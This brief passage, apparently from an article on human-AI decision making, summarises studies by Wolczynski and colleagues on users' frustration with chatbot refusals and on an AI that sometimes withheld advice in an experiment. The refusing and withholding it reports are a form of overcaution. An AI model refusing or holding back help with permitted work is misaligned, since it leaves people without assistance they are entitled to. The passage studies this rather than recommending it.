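Users may also dislike an AI that declines to answer. Wolczynski and colleagues cite studies in which people found chatbots' refusals frustrating, though most of these refusals were on safety grounds. In their own experiment, about three-quarters of participants rated their expertise lower, and this group did not report less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice. When it did, they still had to make the whole decision themselves.
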